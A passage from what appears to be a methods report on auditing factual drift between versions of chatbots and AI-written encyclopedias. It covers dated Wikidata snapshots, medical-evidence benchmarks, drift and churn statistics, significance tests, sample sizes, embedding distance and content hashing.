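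However, a system may ignore the date. If one version of a chatbot answers the dated pope question with "Francis" and the next answers "Leo XIV", the second version may have named the current pope. The change still counts as drift, because the correct answer to the dated question hasn't changed. Also asking the question without a date helps show why the answer changed.

### Comparing dated snapshots

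For facts that do change, the tester needs a record of when they changed. Wikidata stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Barack Obama, born in, Hawaii), and anyone can download dated snapshots of it. *TemporalWiki* (Jang, Ye and colleagues, 2022) compared consecutive monthly snapshots from August to December 2021. It labelled a triple "unchanged" if the earlier snapshot contained it, and "changed" if its subject, relation or object was new.

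They kept a triple only if the subject's Wikipedia article mentioned the object. For changed triples, the article also had to be new or have new text. After further filtering, the comparison of August with September left 6,935 unchanged triples and 1,776 changed ones.

Jang and colleagues wanted to know whether retraining could teach a model new facts without erasing old ones. The unchanged triples are more useful for a drift audit, because a new answer about one of them probably doesn't reflect a new fact. The changed triples help find stale claims. *TiC-LM* (2025) later extended the approach to 61 months, with 10,000 changed and 10,000 unchanged Wikipedia passages for each month.

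The labels describe the database, though, not the world. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that many updates don't reflect real events, and their "changed" group includes old facts newly added to the database. *MQuAKE* (2023) compared Wikidata in April 2021 and April 2023, and found that most differences came from reclassification. For example, the *Encyclopédie* changed from an "encyclopedia" to a "written work". The researchers had to pick out six relations by hand where a change probably reflected a real event, such as the UK's head of government changing from Boris Johnson to Rishi Sunak.

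That example has a gap in it. Liz Truss was prime minister for seven weeks between the two, so a chatbot that named her in October 2022 was right but matches neither snapshot. A timeline with start and end dates avoids the problem. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) uses Wikidata timelines to call a fact "drifted" when

correct answer at the model's training cutoff ≠ correct answer now

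Here "drifted" describes the fact, not the model's claim. The timeline also separates two kinds of wrong answer: stale recall, in which the model names somebody who held the position when the model was trained, and confabulation, in which it names somebody who never held it.

Comparing Wikipedia text directly requires a way to separate factual changes from rewording. *HoH* (2025) compares monthly snapshots and uses language models to filter out edits that don't change a fact. *CHEW* (2024) includes pairs of article versions that differ in wording but show no significant change, which could be used to test such a filter. A filter that mistakes rewording for new facts would lead the tester to excuse real drift in a system's answers.

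Answer keys need dates too, because an outdated key counts justified updates as errors. In *When Benchmarks Age* (2025), larger Qwen models agreed more often with up-to-date search results than with a benchmark's outdated answers.

### Why edits are a poor guide to events

Shrinivasan and Razniewski also measured how often a change in Wikidata reflects a change in the world. They started with the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo, whose entry changed 27 times in 2018. Only two changes reflected events, such as his move to Juventus. Ten filled in missing information, and fifteen were corrections, including one that raised his height from 185 to 185.4 cm.

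They then turned to 2,533 Premier League footballers, whose entries changed 4,429 times in 2020, and inspected 50 changes to each of four properties:

| Property | Event in the world | Late addition | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | 17% | 47% | 35% |
| Awards | 15% | 58% | 26% |
| Competitions entered | 2% | 67% | 31% |
| Country represented | 0% | 76% | 24% |
| All four | 9% | 62% | 29% |

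The sample drew equally from the four properties, so 9% isn't the rate for all edits. But a tester who treated every edit in this sample as a new fact would be wrong about nine times in ten.

Edit counts were no better at showing which properties change in the world. The researchers classed about 15 properties as changeable or stable for each of five groups, such as actors and companies, and compared these labels with what the edit history suggested. They measured agreement with the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged properties that are changeable with the share of changeable properties that are flagged. A perfect score is 1. Edit counts scored from 0 for footballers to 0.48 for music groups.

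Counting the values in an entry worked much better, since a footballer's entry may list six clubs but only one birthplace. This method scored 0.84 to 0.91 for four of the groups. The paper gives 0.70 for politicians, although its own precision and recall figures imply 0.90. Wikipedia activity also had almost no relation to whether the facts about a subject were changing, probably because people mostly edit to fill gaps and fix mistakes.

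The best sign of a real event was a date attached to the new value, such as "Juventus, from 2018". In the sample, 83% of the changes with such a date were real events, and 87% of the real events had one. These rates are based on only about 17 real events. Such dates are also often missing. Almost all the footballers had a dated team, but for the next best property only 3.9% had any date.

Shrinivasan and Razniewski trained simple classifiers to predict whether a property had changed between 2017 and 2020. The text of the Wikipedia article was the best predictor. Its F1 score was 0.83 for footballers' teams, 0.73 for politicians' positions, 0.72 for actors' awards and 0.64 for football clubs' head coaches, compared with about 0.5 for guessing.

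The article came from the end of the period and could already mention the transfer, so this was not really forecasting. Such a classifier can help a tester decide which claims to check first, but it makes too many mistakes to be relied on for any single claim.

### Medicine, where the evidence changes

In 2011, a review by Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical research, found too little evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. By 2019, an updated review found that they may reduce the risk, though perhaps only slightly. The drugs presumably worked much the same in both years. A chatbot would have been justified in changing its answer from "unknown" to "probably a little", but no record of events in the world would show the reason for the change.

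In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) turned 16,501 Cochrane reviews into a dataset called MedRevQA. A language model read each abstract and wrote a question and a verdict of supported, refuted or not enough information. Most of the reviews had never been updated. The others covered 1,535 questions that researchers had reviewed at least twice, and the verdict changed on 512 of these, or a third. Dividing 512 by all 16,501 reviews would give a misleading 3%, because most of them had no second verdict to compare.

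Two annotators checked all 512 questions by hand, so they are a useful dated record of changing evidence. They are less convincing as a test of outdated knowledge. Vladika and colleagues gave the questions to GPT-4o, Mistral 24B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 7B, DeepSeek-V3, OLMo 2 13B, PMC-LLaMA 13B and BioMistral 7B. The share of answers that matched the outdated verdict ranged from 32.0% for OLMo 2 to 40.6% for DeepSeek-V3.

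The researchers conclude that all the models rely on outdated knowledge. But with only three possible verdicts, random guessing would pick the outdated one a third of the time. Llama and OLMo also scored better against the latest verdicts than against the outdated ones. The drop in average scores on reviews published after 2016 is somewhat better evidence that models are most accurate on older medicine.

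*Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (Guan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses clinical guidelines instead. Its benchmark, TempoMed-Bench, has 721 multiple-choice questions based on cases where an organization revised its own recommendation. Each question offers the current recommendation, the outdated one, two wrong options and "I don't know". The paper tests 14 models: GPT-5, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-14B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-4B, MedGemma-27B, MedGemma-1.5-4B, MedGemma-4B, Gemma-3-4B and OLMo-3-7B.

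GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time, the outdated one 15.1% and either of the wrong options 2.9%. Unlike the MedRevQA result, this one is not easily explained by guessing, because a model that guessed would choose the two wrong options combined twice as often as the outdated one. Llama-3.2-3B chose the outdated recommendation most often, at 27.1%.

The models' accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of its level for current guidelines when the question asked for the guideline of an earlier year. Guan and colleagues also asked five of the models whether they agreed with the old and the new recommendation as of each year from 2000 to 2026. The correct answers to both questions switch in the year of the revision. GPT-5's answers both switched in that year in 3.6% of cases and GPT-4.1's in 1.8%, while those of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and MedGemma-4B never did.

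Those percentages fit a sample of 55 cases, so GPT-5 probably passed two of them. The test is also strict, because each case involves 54 answers and one stray answer may break the pattern. Even so, the result suggests that a single answer to a dated medical question is weak evidence of drift.

Search tools helped unevenly. GPT-5's accuracy on the older guidelines rose from 37.7% to 51.9% with a toolkit called ToolUniverse, but its accuracy on current guidelines fell from 79.7% to 76.6% with another, Biomni. Without tools, GPT-5's accuracy on current guidelines was 70.7% in the main results and 79.7% in this comparison, so differences of a few points mean little.

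An audit should name in advance the organization whose guidelines count as evidence. Medical bodies often disagree, so without this rule a tester could excuse almost any change in a system's answer by finding a guideline that supports the new answer.

### How the form of the question affects the result

A tester can ask a model to supply an answer or to confirm one, and the results may conflict. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, such as a cure for an imaginary disease. The models were two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2. The researchers then changed the answers in the training text and continued training.

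When asked open questions, the models gave the new answer and almost never the old one. But when asked whether the old answer was correct, they tended to say yes, while also accepting the new one. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state. The new training text never said that the old answer was no longer true, and the researchers think real-world updates rarely do either.

Suppose a chatbot in this state learned about the 2025 papal election. It would answer "Leo XIV" when asked who the pope is, but would also agree that Francis is the pope. A tester who asked only the open question would record a justified update, while one who asked only about Francis would record a stale claim. It's better to ask the open question and about both names, using the same wording for every version of the chatbot. Changing the form of the question between versions could make a model appear to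 drift when it hasn't changed.

The tester should also ask about somebody who has never been pope, because some models answer yes to almost any question. In the yearly test by Guan and colleagues, MedGemma-4B in 53% of cases agreed with both the old and the new recommendation for every year.

Open questions are also harder than yes-or-no questions. When asked for basketball scores from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score about half the time. In yes-or-no questions, it accepted the right score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. A fact that looks unstable in open questions may therefore look fairly stable in yes-or-no questions.

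The evidence for a multi-verse state in commercial models is weaker. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 whether a song had held a certain position on the Billboard Hot 100 in a given week. The models rejected songs that had held the position a week earlier or later less often than they rejected random songs from the top ten. But a chart for a given week remains true after a new one comes out. Gemini 3 Flash was also about as likely to accept the following week's song as the previous week's, which looks more like an error about dates than the persistence of an old answer. GPT 5.4 was more likely to accept songs from earlier weeks than from later ones.

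### Tracking the sources behind a claim

If a system records its sources, the tester can watch those sources for changes. *EA-Graph* (Hsu, Chi and Everett, 2026) does this for AI coding agents, whose earlier checks may no longer hold after somebody updates the code those checks depend on. It links each claim to the exact pieces of content that supported it and stores a hash (a short value computed from the content) of each piece. If the hash of the current content doesn't match the stored one, the content has changed. EA-Graph then classifies each claim as unaffected, affected or unprovable.

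The same scheme could apply to the Velisk Dam. Suppose the claim about its capacity rests on one cell in a table on the water authority's website. If the authority changes a phone number on the page, the claim is unaffected. If the cell changes, the claim is affected and the tester has to reread the cell. If the authority replaces the table and puts the new one behind a login, the claim is unprovable, because the source has changed and the tester can't read the new version.

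An unprovable claim isn't necessarily false. Hsu and colleagues separate the decision to keep or remove a claim from the claim's status, so an encyclopedia could keep a figure with a note that its source is missing. If the figure changes between versions while the source is missing, and no other evidence shows whether the underlying fact has changed, the decision procedure should return "cannot be determined".

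Tracking exact passages matters because tracking whole documents produces too many false alarms. In tests by Hsu and colleagues, tracking whole files flagged about 88 of 96 program behaviours as possibly affected when only about 17 were. Claude Haiku 4.5 identified the affected and unprovable claims with a median F1 score of 1.00 when it had EA-Graph's records and 0.27 when it had ordinary written notes. The stronger Claude Sonnet 5 did nearly as well without the records. These tests all used artificially generated code, so they don't show how well the method would work for an encyclopedia.

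A program's behaviour follows from its code, but a web page only describes a reservoir, which can fill with silt while the page stays the same. The claim would then keep its "unaffected" status. Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *AI-Assisted Engineering Should Track the Epistemic Status and Temporal Validity*, suggest giving each piece of evidence a "valid until" date. After that date, its reliability score drops to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 until somebody renews it. In two of their own software projects, 20–25% of design decisions rested on stale evidence within two months.

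How often a fact usually changes could determine when a claim about it expires. Shrinivasan and Razniewski note that Wikidata's life expectancy figures change about once a year and a company's net profit every quarter.

EA-Graph's main limit is that it cannot detect changes in sources missing from its record. A claim that depends on such a source stays marked "unaffected", just like one that is still sound. Hsu and colleagues recommend compiling the list of sources in two independent ways and comparing the results. With an answer engine, a tester could compare the cited pages with all the pages the engine retrieved, if the operator discloses them. A chatbot without search leaves no such record, so testers have to rely on questions with fixed answers and on outside records of facts and evidence. A changed claim that neither covers remains undetermined.

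## Calculating how much the answers have drifted

A tester has to find which claims changed before asking why. This is hard because two versions of an article rarely share many sentences, and a chatbot rarely answers twice in the same words. Some apparent change also comes from chance or from mistakes in the comparison, so the tester needs to know how much change the comparison would show if nothing had changed.

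### Matching claims across versions

One claim implies another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. "Engineers completed the Velisk Dam in March 1964" implies "Engineers completed the Velisk Dam in 1964", but the reverse doesn't hold. Two claims mean the same thing when each implies the other. Testers usually give both claims to a language model and have it check for implication in each direction.

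The tester first pairs up claims that have the same subject and relation, then sets any hedge aside and runs the test both ways:

| Earlier version | Later version | Earlier implies later | Later implies earlier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| completed in 1964 | finished in 1964 | yes | yes | same |
| completed in 1964 | completed in 1966 | no | no | changed value |
| completed in 1964 | completed in March 1964 | no | yes | more specific |
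| completed in 1964 | completed in the 1960s | yes | no | less specific |
| probably displaced about 9,000 | displaced about 9,000 | yes | yes | only the hedge changed |
| – | cost 80 million dollars | – | – | added |
| held 340 million m³ in 2019 | – | – | – | dropped |

Two claims may both be true even if neither implies the other. One version might name a French firm as a builder of the dam and the next might name a Swiss firm, and perhaps both worked on it. Because these claims don't contradict each other, the tester records one dropped claim and one added claim.

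When a claim's value changes, the next step is to decide whether the underlying fact changed. If only the hedging changes, the difference counts toward the uncertainty score, because the claim itself is the same. It makes sense to report added and dropped claims separately, since a rewrite that doubles an article's length adds dozens of claims without altering any old ones.

Extraction can also make claims seem added or dropped when they weren't. The LLMpedia prompt keeps at most ten claims per article. If two versions each contain the same forty claims, the extracting model may pick a different ten from each, and most of the claims picked from the earlier version will seem to have been dropped. It is safer to extract claims from the earlier version and test each one against the full text of the later version, then do the same in the other direction.

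For a chatbot, the tester sorts repeated answers to one question into groups with the same meaning, with a separate group for "I don't know". Vague answers are hard to sort because "the 1960s" fits with both "1964" and "1966", so it helps to ask for the year explicitly.

### The noise floor

The noise floor is the amount of apparent change a tester finds when comparing a version with itself. *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* (2018) describes an early form of the idea. It measures how far predictions differ when the same network is trained twice, and argues that two different versions should differ at least as much.

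An outsider can't retrain a commercial model but can ask it the same questions again. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls this a null test because the measured difference between two independent samples from one model should be zero. Kaplan studied dispositions, such as whether a model goes along with harmful requests, but the test works for facts too. The closest earlier counterpart Kaplan found was in a study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who reported mismatch rates of 2.8% and 7.0% between repeated answers from the same version. If 7% of answers changed after an update, the change could therefore be entirely noise.

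Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove the problem. Cacioli compared Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 using ten sampled answers per question, then using a single answer at temperature zero. The single answers missed 179 of the 425 changes that the repeated sampling had classed as reliable. They also flagged 329 questions as changed, but 83 of those, about a quarter, showed no reliable change. (The abstract describes this as a quarter of the unchanged questions, but it's a quarter of the flagged ones. About 5% of the unchanged questions were flagged.) Single answers can miss a change because a model's preferred answer can fall from 90% of samples to 60% and still be the most probable, so the zero-temperature output may stay the same.

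A stored article has no sampling noise, but the comparison can still go wrong because the model extracting the claims may miss some and the model matching them may misjudge others. Anyone comparing two versions of Grokipedia should therefore first run the whole procedure on two copies of the same version. If 4% of the claims are marked as changed, for example, then 4% is the procedure's noise floor.

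It's also worth measuring how many real changes the procedure misses. Kaplan did the equivalent by fine-tuning models on harmful advice in known proportions, to see how small a shift the test could pick up. With an encyclopedia, the tester can edit 50 facts in a copy of an article collection and count how many the procedure finds. If *d* is the share of real changes it detects, *f* the share of unchanged claims it wrongly flags, and *t* the true rate of change, then

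observed rate = *t* × *d* + (1 − *t*) × *f*

and so

*t* = (observed rate − *f*) / (*d* − *f*)

If the procedure finds 40 of the 50 planted changes, *d* is 0.8. An observed rate of 9% with a noise floor of 4% then implies a true rate of about 6.6%. If the planted changes are more obvious than the real ones, *d* is too high and the estimated true rate is too low.

### A drift statistic for one question

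With a chatbot, the noise differs from question to question, so the correction has to as well. Say the system gives answer *k* with share *p*ₖ in the old version and *q*ₖ in the new one. The disagreement between two answers is the probability that they differ:

between versions = 1 − Σ *p*ₖ*q*ₖ

within the old version = 1 − Σ *p*ₖ²

within the new version = 1 − Σ *q*ₖ²

Doubling the disagreement between versions and subtracting both disagreements within versions makes the ones cancel:

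drift = 2(1 − Σ *p*ₖ*q*ₖ) − (1 − Σ *p*ₖ²) − (1 − Σ *q*ₖ²) = Σ (*p*ₖ − *q*ₖ)²

This is zero when one version gives each answer as often as the other does. It reaches its maximum of 2 when each version gives only one answer and the two answers differ.

Suppose the old version gives 1964 as the dam's year of completion 90% of the time and 1966 the other 10%, while the new version gives 1964 60% of the time and 1966 the other 40%. Two answers from different versions disagree with probability 1 − (0.54 + 0.04) = 0.42. Two answers from the same version disagree with probability 0.18 for the old version and 0.48 for the new one. The drift is therefore 2 × 0.42 − 0.18 − 0.48 = 0.18, which equals the sum of the squared differences between the versions' probabilities for each year, 0.3² + 0.3².

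The drift is zero for the medieval city from earlier, where the engine split 14 to 6 between two population figures in both January and June. A January answer and a June answer again disagree with probability 0.42, but so do two answers from the same month. Somebody who asked each question once per version would see the same rate of changed answers in this example and the previous one.

The formula uses the true shares, but a tester has only samples. Ten answers per version give 100 ordered pairs within each version, and ten of these pair an answer with itself. Because these self-pairs always agree, including them makes the disagreement within versions look too small and the drift too large. For an unchanged model that splits evenly between two answers, the expected value of the estimated drift would be 0.1, more than half the value in the dam example.

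The remedy is to count only the 90 pairs that don't compare an answer with itself. If the samples split nine to one in the old version and six to four in the new, the disagreements within versions become 18/90 = 0.20 and 48/90 = 0.53, and the estimated drift is about 0.11 instead of 0.18. The corrected estimate is sometimes negative. Negative estimates are valid because, when there is no drift, the estimates must fall on both sides of zero to average zero. Replacing them with zero before averaging brings the bias back.

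More data of the same kind won't remove such a bias. Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, show this for a similar measure, the absolute gap in a model's rates between two groups of people. In their example the old model has no gap, but samples of 500 and 2,000 people from the two groups show an average gap of 1.99 percentage points, because taking absolute values stops positive and negative errors from cancelling. The updated model has a real gap of 5 points, and its estimate is almost unbiased. The audit therefore reports an average increase of about 3 points instead of 5, and repeating it over ten periods narrows the uncertainty around that figure without correcting it.

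The statistic treats all differences alike, so a change from 1964 to 1966 counts as much as one from 1964 to 1864. It's a simple case of an energy distance, whose general form lets the tester replace "same or different" with a numerical distance, such as the number of years between two answers.

### Churn and negative flips

The most direct measure of drift across a set of questions is churn, the share of answers that change. *Launch and Iterate* (Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues, 2016) defined it as the expected share of examples on which two models give different predictions. The paper was about classifiers at Google that chose between two labels, where any change must turn a right answer wrong or a wrong one right, so churn equals the sum *a* + *b* given earlier. With open questions, churn is broader than that sum because it also counts one wrong answer replacing another. Calculating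 churn doesn't require an answer key.

In an example from Cormier and colleagues, one model is right 90% of the time and its successor is right 91% of the time. The churn is 1% if the successor fixed 1% of the answers and changed nothing else, but 19% if the two models make their mistakes on entirely different examples.

The negative flip rate counts only the answers that go from right to wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) introduced it for image recognition. The paper compared two copies of the same network, trained on the same images from different random starting points. Both were 78.3% accurate, but they differed on 10.4% of the test images. If gains and losses were equal, replacing one copy with the other would give a negative flip rate of 5.2%, with no gain in accuracy. Replacing AlexNet, an early network, with a much more accurate one still changed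 the answers for about 3% of the images from right to wrong.

The denominator varies between papers. Yan and colleagues divide by all test items, while Sheng and Lu divide by the items that the old model got right, which always gives a figure at least as high. Take a system that was right on 80 of 100 questions and is now right on 82:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 75 | 5 |
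| Old version wrong | 7 | 13 |

The negative flip rate is 5% by the 2020 definition and 6.25% by Sheng and Lu's. Churn in correctness is 12%, six times the two-point net gain. Churn in the original sense is higher if any of the 13 questions that stayed wrong got a different wrong answer.

A low negative flip rate is easier to get when there are few errors. Yan and colleagues therefore also divide the rate by what would be expected if the two versions made their mistakes independently. Here the expected rate is 0.80 × 0.18 = 14.4%, so the relative rate is about 35%. For language models, *MUSCLE* reports negative flip rates above 60% on some tasks, and more negative flips in updates that improved performance only slightly.

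None of these rates is yet a measure of unjustified drift, because some of the changes may be justified.

### Whether the change exceeds chance

McNemar's test asks whether the gains and losses are too unequal for chance. It ignores the questions that didn't flip:

statistic = (losses − gains)² / (losses + gains) = (5 − 7)² / 12 = 0.33

The usual threshold is 3.84, which the statistic would exceed by chance about 5% of the time. So there's no good evidence that the new version is more accurate. With only 12 flips, it's better to calculate the probability exactly, treating each flip as a fair coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 5 to 7 would occur about 77% of the time, and it would take 10 gains and 2 losses to be significant at the 5% level.

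The statistic is zero whenever as many answers became correct as became incorrect, no matter how many changed, so a low value doesn't show that the system was stable. A drift audit therefore needs a second test of whether the answers changed by more than the noise floor.

A permutation test does this with few assumptions. The tester pools both versions' answers to a question, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and calculates the drift between the groups. After many rounds, the share of random splits with at least as much drift as the two versions showed is the p-value, the probability of seeing that much drift by chance. In the dam example, with nine and one against six and four, about 30% of all possible splits show at least as much drift, so ten answers per version are too few to establish even this fairly large shift. With fifty answers per version in the same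 proportions, only about one split in a thousand would show that much drift.

For the whole system, the tester shuffles within each question and averages the drift across questions. The shuffling has to move individual answers. Cacioli also ran a permutation test, but the published thresholds suggest that it kept each question's ten answers together and swapped only the version labels. Such a swap turns a gain into a loss but can't remove a change. For Qwen, 560 questions had changed reliably, and the threshold of 299 is almost exactly the one 560 coin tosses would give. So the test seems to have checked whether gains outnumbered losses, much like McNemar's, and couldn't check whether the churn exceeded noise.

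The Llama figures are harder to accept. The threshold of 229 fits the 426 questions that changed on the full benchmark, but Cacioli compares it with 321 gains and 270 losses, which add up to 591. The full benchmark had about 220 gains and 206 losses, both below the threshold.

Testing many questions separately also produces false alarms. With 1,000 questions and a 5% threshold, about 50 will seem to have drifted even if none did. Two corrections are common, and *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, offers both. Holm's method limits the chance of even one false alarm. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, flagging questions until a p-value exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged questions. It ranks the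 p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is at most 0.05 × rank / number of tests, and flags that question and all those ranked before it.

Suppose five questions have p-values of 0.004, 0.012, 0.018, 0.045 and 0.4. Without correction, four would count as drift. Benjamini–Hochberg counts three and Holm counts two. An audit looking for claims to check by hand can tolerate some false alarms, so Benjamini–Hochberg is usually the better choice. Holm suits a public accusation that a particular answer changed. With either method, the correction has to cover every test that was run, so *evalci* applies it to all the comparisons, not only those a user chooses to report.

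If the tester samples a system every week but doesn't know when its answers changed, change-point detection can estimate the date. The simplest form splits the series at every possible week, calculates the drift between everything before and everything after, and picks the week with the most drift. Because the largest of many values can be large by chance, the tester repeats the search on copies of the series with the weeks shuffled and compares the real maximum with the maxima from those copies. This method finds a single abrupt change fairly well but does worse with slow drift. It could also miss a change that was later reversed, since a system that changed its answer in March and changed it back in May could show little drift when the series is split at either date.

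Comparing each version only with the previous one has a similar weakness, because several small shifts can each stay below the noise floor and still add up. Ceross and Zhu compare every updated model with the unchanged original on the same data. A tester of a closed system often can't keep the original running but can save its answers for later comparison.

### How many claims an audit needs

An audit that finds no changes only puts an upper limit on the rate of change. If the true rate is *r*, the probability of seeing no changes in *n* independent claims is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit of approximately 3/*n* at 95% confidence. An audit that checks 300 claims and finds no changes can therefore rule out only rates above roughly 1%. In an encyclopedia with ten million claims, 100,000 could have changed without the audit finding any of them.

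That calculation assumes the procedure catches every change. If it catches 80%, the limit rises to about 1.25%.

It also assumes independence, and claims from the same article tend to change together when the operator regenerates the text. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for clustered data of this kind. As a rough guide, 300 claims with ten from each of 30 articles are worth

300 / (1 + 9 × correlation)

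independent claims. At a correlation of 0.2 that is about 107, and the limit rises from 1% to 2.8%. Paraphrases need the same care. Kaplan asked each of 30 questions in six wordings and still counted 30 independent units, not 180. No changes in 180 would rule out rates above 1.7%, but no changes in 30 rule out only rates above 9.5%.

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes prediction noise from data noise. Prediction noise comes from the model answering the same question differently each time, and taking more samples per question reduces it. Data noise comes from the choice of questions, and resampling the same ones does not reduce it. A tester who wants to know whether one medical answer has drifted should therefore ask that question fifty times, while one who wants a drift rate for the whole system will usually do better with more questions and fewer repeats.

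Both versions should get the same questions. In the example of 80 and 82 right answers, treating the results as two unrelated samples gives the two-point gain a standard error of about 5.5 points. Pairing the results by question reduces the error to 3.5 points, because the 88 questions whose results didn't change no longer add noise.

Small differences still need large samples. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from a 4% noise floor to 6%, a tester needs about 1,900 claims in each of the two comparisons. Cormier and colleagues point out that the total number of questions matters less than the number of answers that change. If an update affects one answer in a thousand, a test with 10,000 questions will contain about ten changes, and nine of them must be improvements for the update to count as significantly better.

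The tester should also decide beforehand how much drift is too much. Ceross and Zhu used a margin of half a percentage point in 2,000 simulated audits and calculated the uncertainty interval from the same data in two standard ways. The first method gave 78 correct conclusions and 3 wrong ones, the second gave 376 correct and 43 wrong, and the remaining audits were inconclusive. The second method reached far more conclusions, but about a tenth of them were wrong, compared with about 4% for the first.

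### What embedding distance adds

Many monitoring tools compare embeddings instead of claims. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists. The distance between two texts is usually one minus the cosine of the angle between their lists.

The method takes little compute and needs neither claim extraction nor a judge, so it can cover every article in an encyclopedia, while claim matching could cover only a sample. It may also detect a change in tone or emphasis when the claims stay the same, as in the two versions of the politician's biography.

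But the distance combines changes in style, length and fact into one number. Changing the dam's completion date from 1964 to 1966 will usually move the text very little, because only one digit changes and the text is still about the same dam. Rewriting the article for ten-year-olds without changing any facts will usually move it much further. You can't tell from a high score which claim changed, or whether the system corrected a mistake or made one. Scores from different embedding models also aren't comparable, so an unannounced update to the embedding model could look like drift in the encyclopedia.

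Sheng and Lu tested whether a related measure, the cosine distance between the old and new model's internal representations of the same text, could predict which right answers would turn wrong after an update to an open model. No signal they tried, including this one, worked best across all tasks and updates. They could calculate the distance for only three of their five main model pairs, because the two models' representations must have the same size.

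Embedding distance is probably most useful for deciding which articles to check first. The tester ranks the articles by distance and matches claims in those that moved most. The tester also matches claims in a random sample of the rest, because the rest will contain most of the changed digits.

### Global-Liar, an early test of GPT versions

In *Global-Liar*, Mirza, Coelho and colleagues (2024) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced. They collected 600 statements, 100 from each of six world regions, half of them true and half false. Half dated from before the models' training data ended in September 2021. They asked each version to label every statement "true", "false" or "unclear" five times at temperature zero. All the queries ran between July and October 2023, so the versions were tested at about the same time.

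The stability score is the share of the five runs that gave the most common verdict, averaged over the statements. At temperature zero, every model version scored high. As the temperature rose, GPT-4 stayed fairly steady and the June versions of GPT-3.5 became the least consistent. Scores were lower for statements about events after the training data ended.

The measure describes repeatability within a version, so it provides a kind of noise floor but can't detect drift. A model that answered "true" five times in March and "false" five times in June would get a perfect score in both months. The measure doesn't indicate accuracy either. When Zheng and colleagues compared 26 models, those that were more consistent on their right answers also tended to be more consistent on their wrong ones, with a correlation of 0.81 when the models were given no examples first.

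The best-known result is that GPT-4 got worse. On the 300 older statements, its accuracy fell from 81.6% in March to 74.6% in June. The published error counts show where the loss came from:

| GPT-4 version | True statements: "true" / "unclear" / "false" | False statements: "false" / "unclear" / "true" |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 141 / 9 / 0 | 104 / 19 / 27 |
| June 2023 | 107 / 42 / 1 | 117 / 12 / 21 |

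The June version recognized more of the false statements and gave fewer wrong verdicts overall, 22 compared with 27. Its accuracy fell because it called many more true statements "unclear", which Mirza and colleagues scored as wrong, though they note its caution. This matters for a drift audit because most of the lost accuracy came from verdicts the system withdrew, and very little from new false claims.

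The totals don't show how many individual verdicts changed, but there must have been at least 34 losses and 13 gains. With those minimums, McNemar's statistic would be 9.4. It would drop below 3.84 only if more than about 114 of the 300 results had flipped, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the overall fall.

Results for single regions are less reliable. GPT-4's accuracy on African statements fell from 64% to 48%, but with 50 statements per region that is a net loss of eight correct answers. Mirza and colleagues also fitted a regression to test the differences between regions and versions. It treats all 15,000 rows (600 statements × five models × five runs) as independent. The five runs are nearly identical at temperature zero, which alone makes the standard errors too small by a factor of up to 2.2. After correcting for this, the difference between the two GPT-4 versions would still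 be more than three standard errors from zero. The models' reported advantage on European statements over those from Asia and the Pacific would shrink to about one standard error, which is no evidence of a difference.

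## Using hashes and version histories to detect changed content

Matching claims with a language model is slow, and much of the text in a large encyclopedia may not have changed between two versions. Comparing hashes finds the unchanged text in seconds, so the tester can use the model only on the rest. If someone recorded an article's hash on a given day, it can also help establish what the article contained then.

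### What equal and different hashes show

SHA-256, the usual hash function, is a public procedure that turns content of any length into 256 bits, which software normally displays as 64 characters. The word "hello" gives a value beginning 2cf24dba, while "Hello" gives one beginning 185f8db3.

To check whether an article has changed, the tester saves a copy in January and another in June, computes the hash of each, and compares the two values. If they're equal, the copies are identical in practice, because there are about 10⁷⁷ possible values and nobody has published two different inputs that share one. The older functions MD5 and SHA-1 no longer offer that assurance, because researchers have built different files with the same hash.

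If the hashes differ, the copies differ by at least one character. An extra comma and a complete rewrite each change about half of the 256 bits, so the tester can't tell from the hashes how large the change was, or whether it affected a date or only a comma.

Nobody can recover an article's text from its hash. A tester who kept only a hash from January could show in June that the article had changed, but not what it used to contain, so it's best to keep the text as well.

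An unchanged hash doesn't mean the article is up to date. An article that still names Francis as the current pope has the same hash as before, even though the claim is now outdated.

### Choosing what to hash

The tester can hash the system's output at several levels, or hash the things it depends on. The choice determines which changes show up:

| Content | What an equal hash shows | What can change the hash although no fact changed |
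|---|---|---|
| Raw answer | same characters | sampling, spacing, word order |
| Normalised text | same text after an agreed clean-up | any rewording |
| Claim record | same subject, relation, value and date | an extraction mistake, a different unit |
| Source page | same page content | advertisements, menus, visitor counters |
| System settings | same recorded settings | a reordered settings file |

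Normalising text means putting it into an agreed form before hashing it. Some normalisation is essential because the letter é, for instance, can be stored as one character or as an "e" followed by a separate accent, and the two look the same on a screen but have different hashes. Going much further risks hiding real changes. Removing all punctuation turns 1.5 million into 15 million, and ignoring capitals turns "US" into "us".

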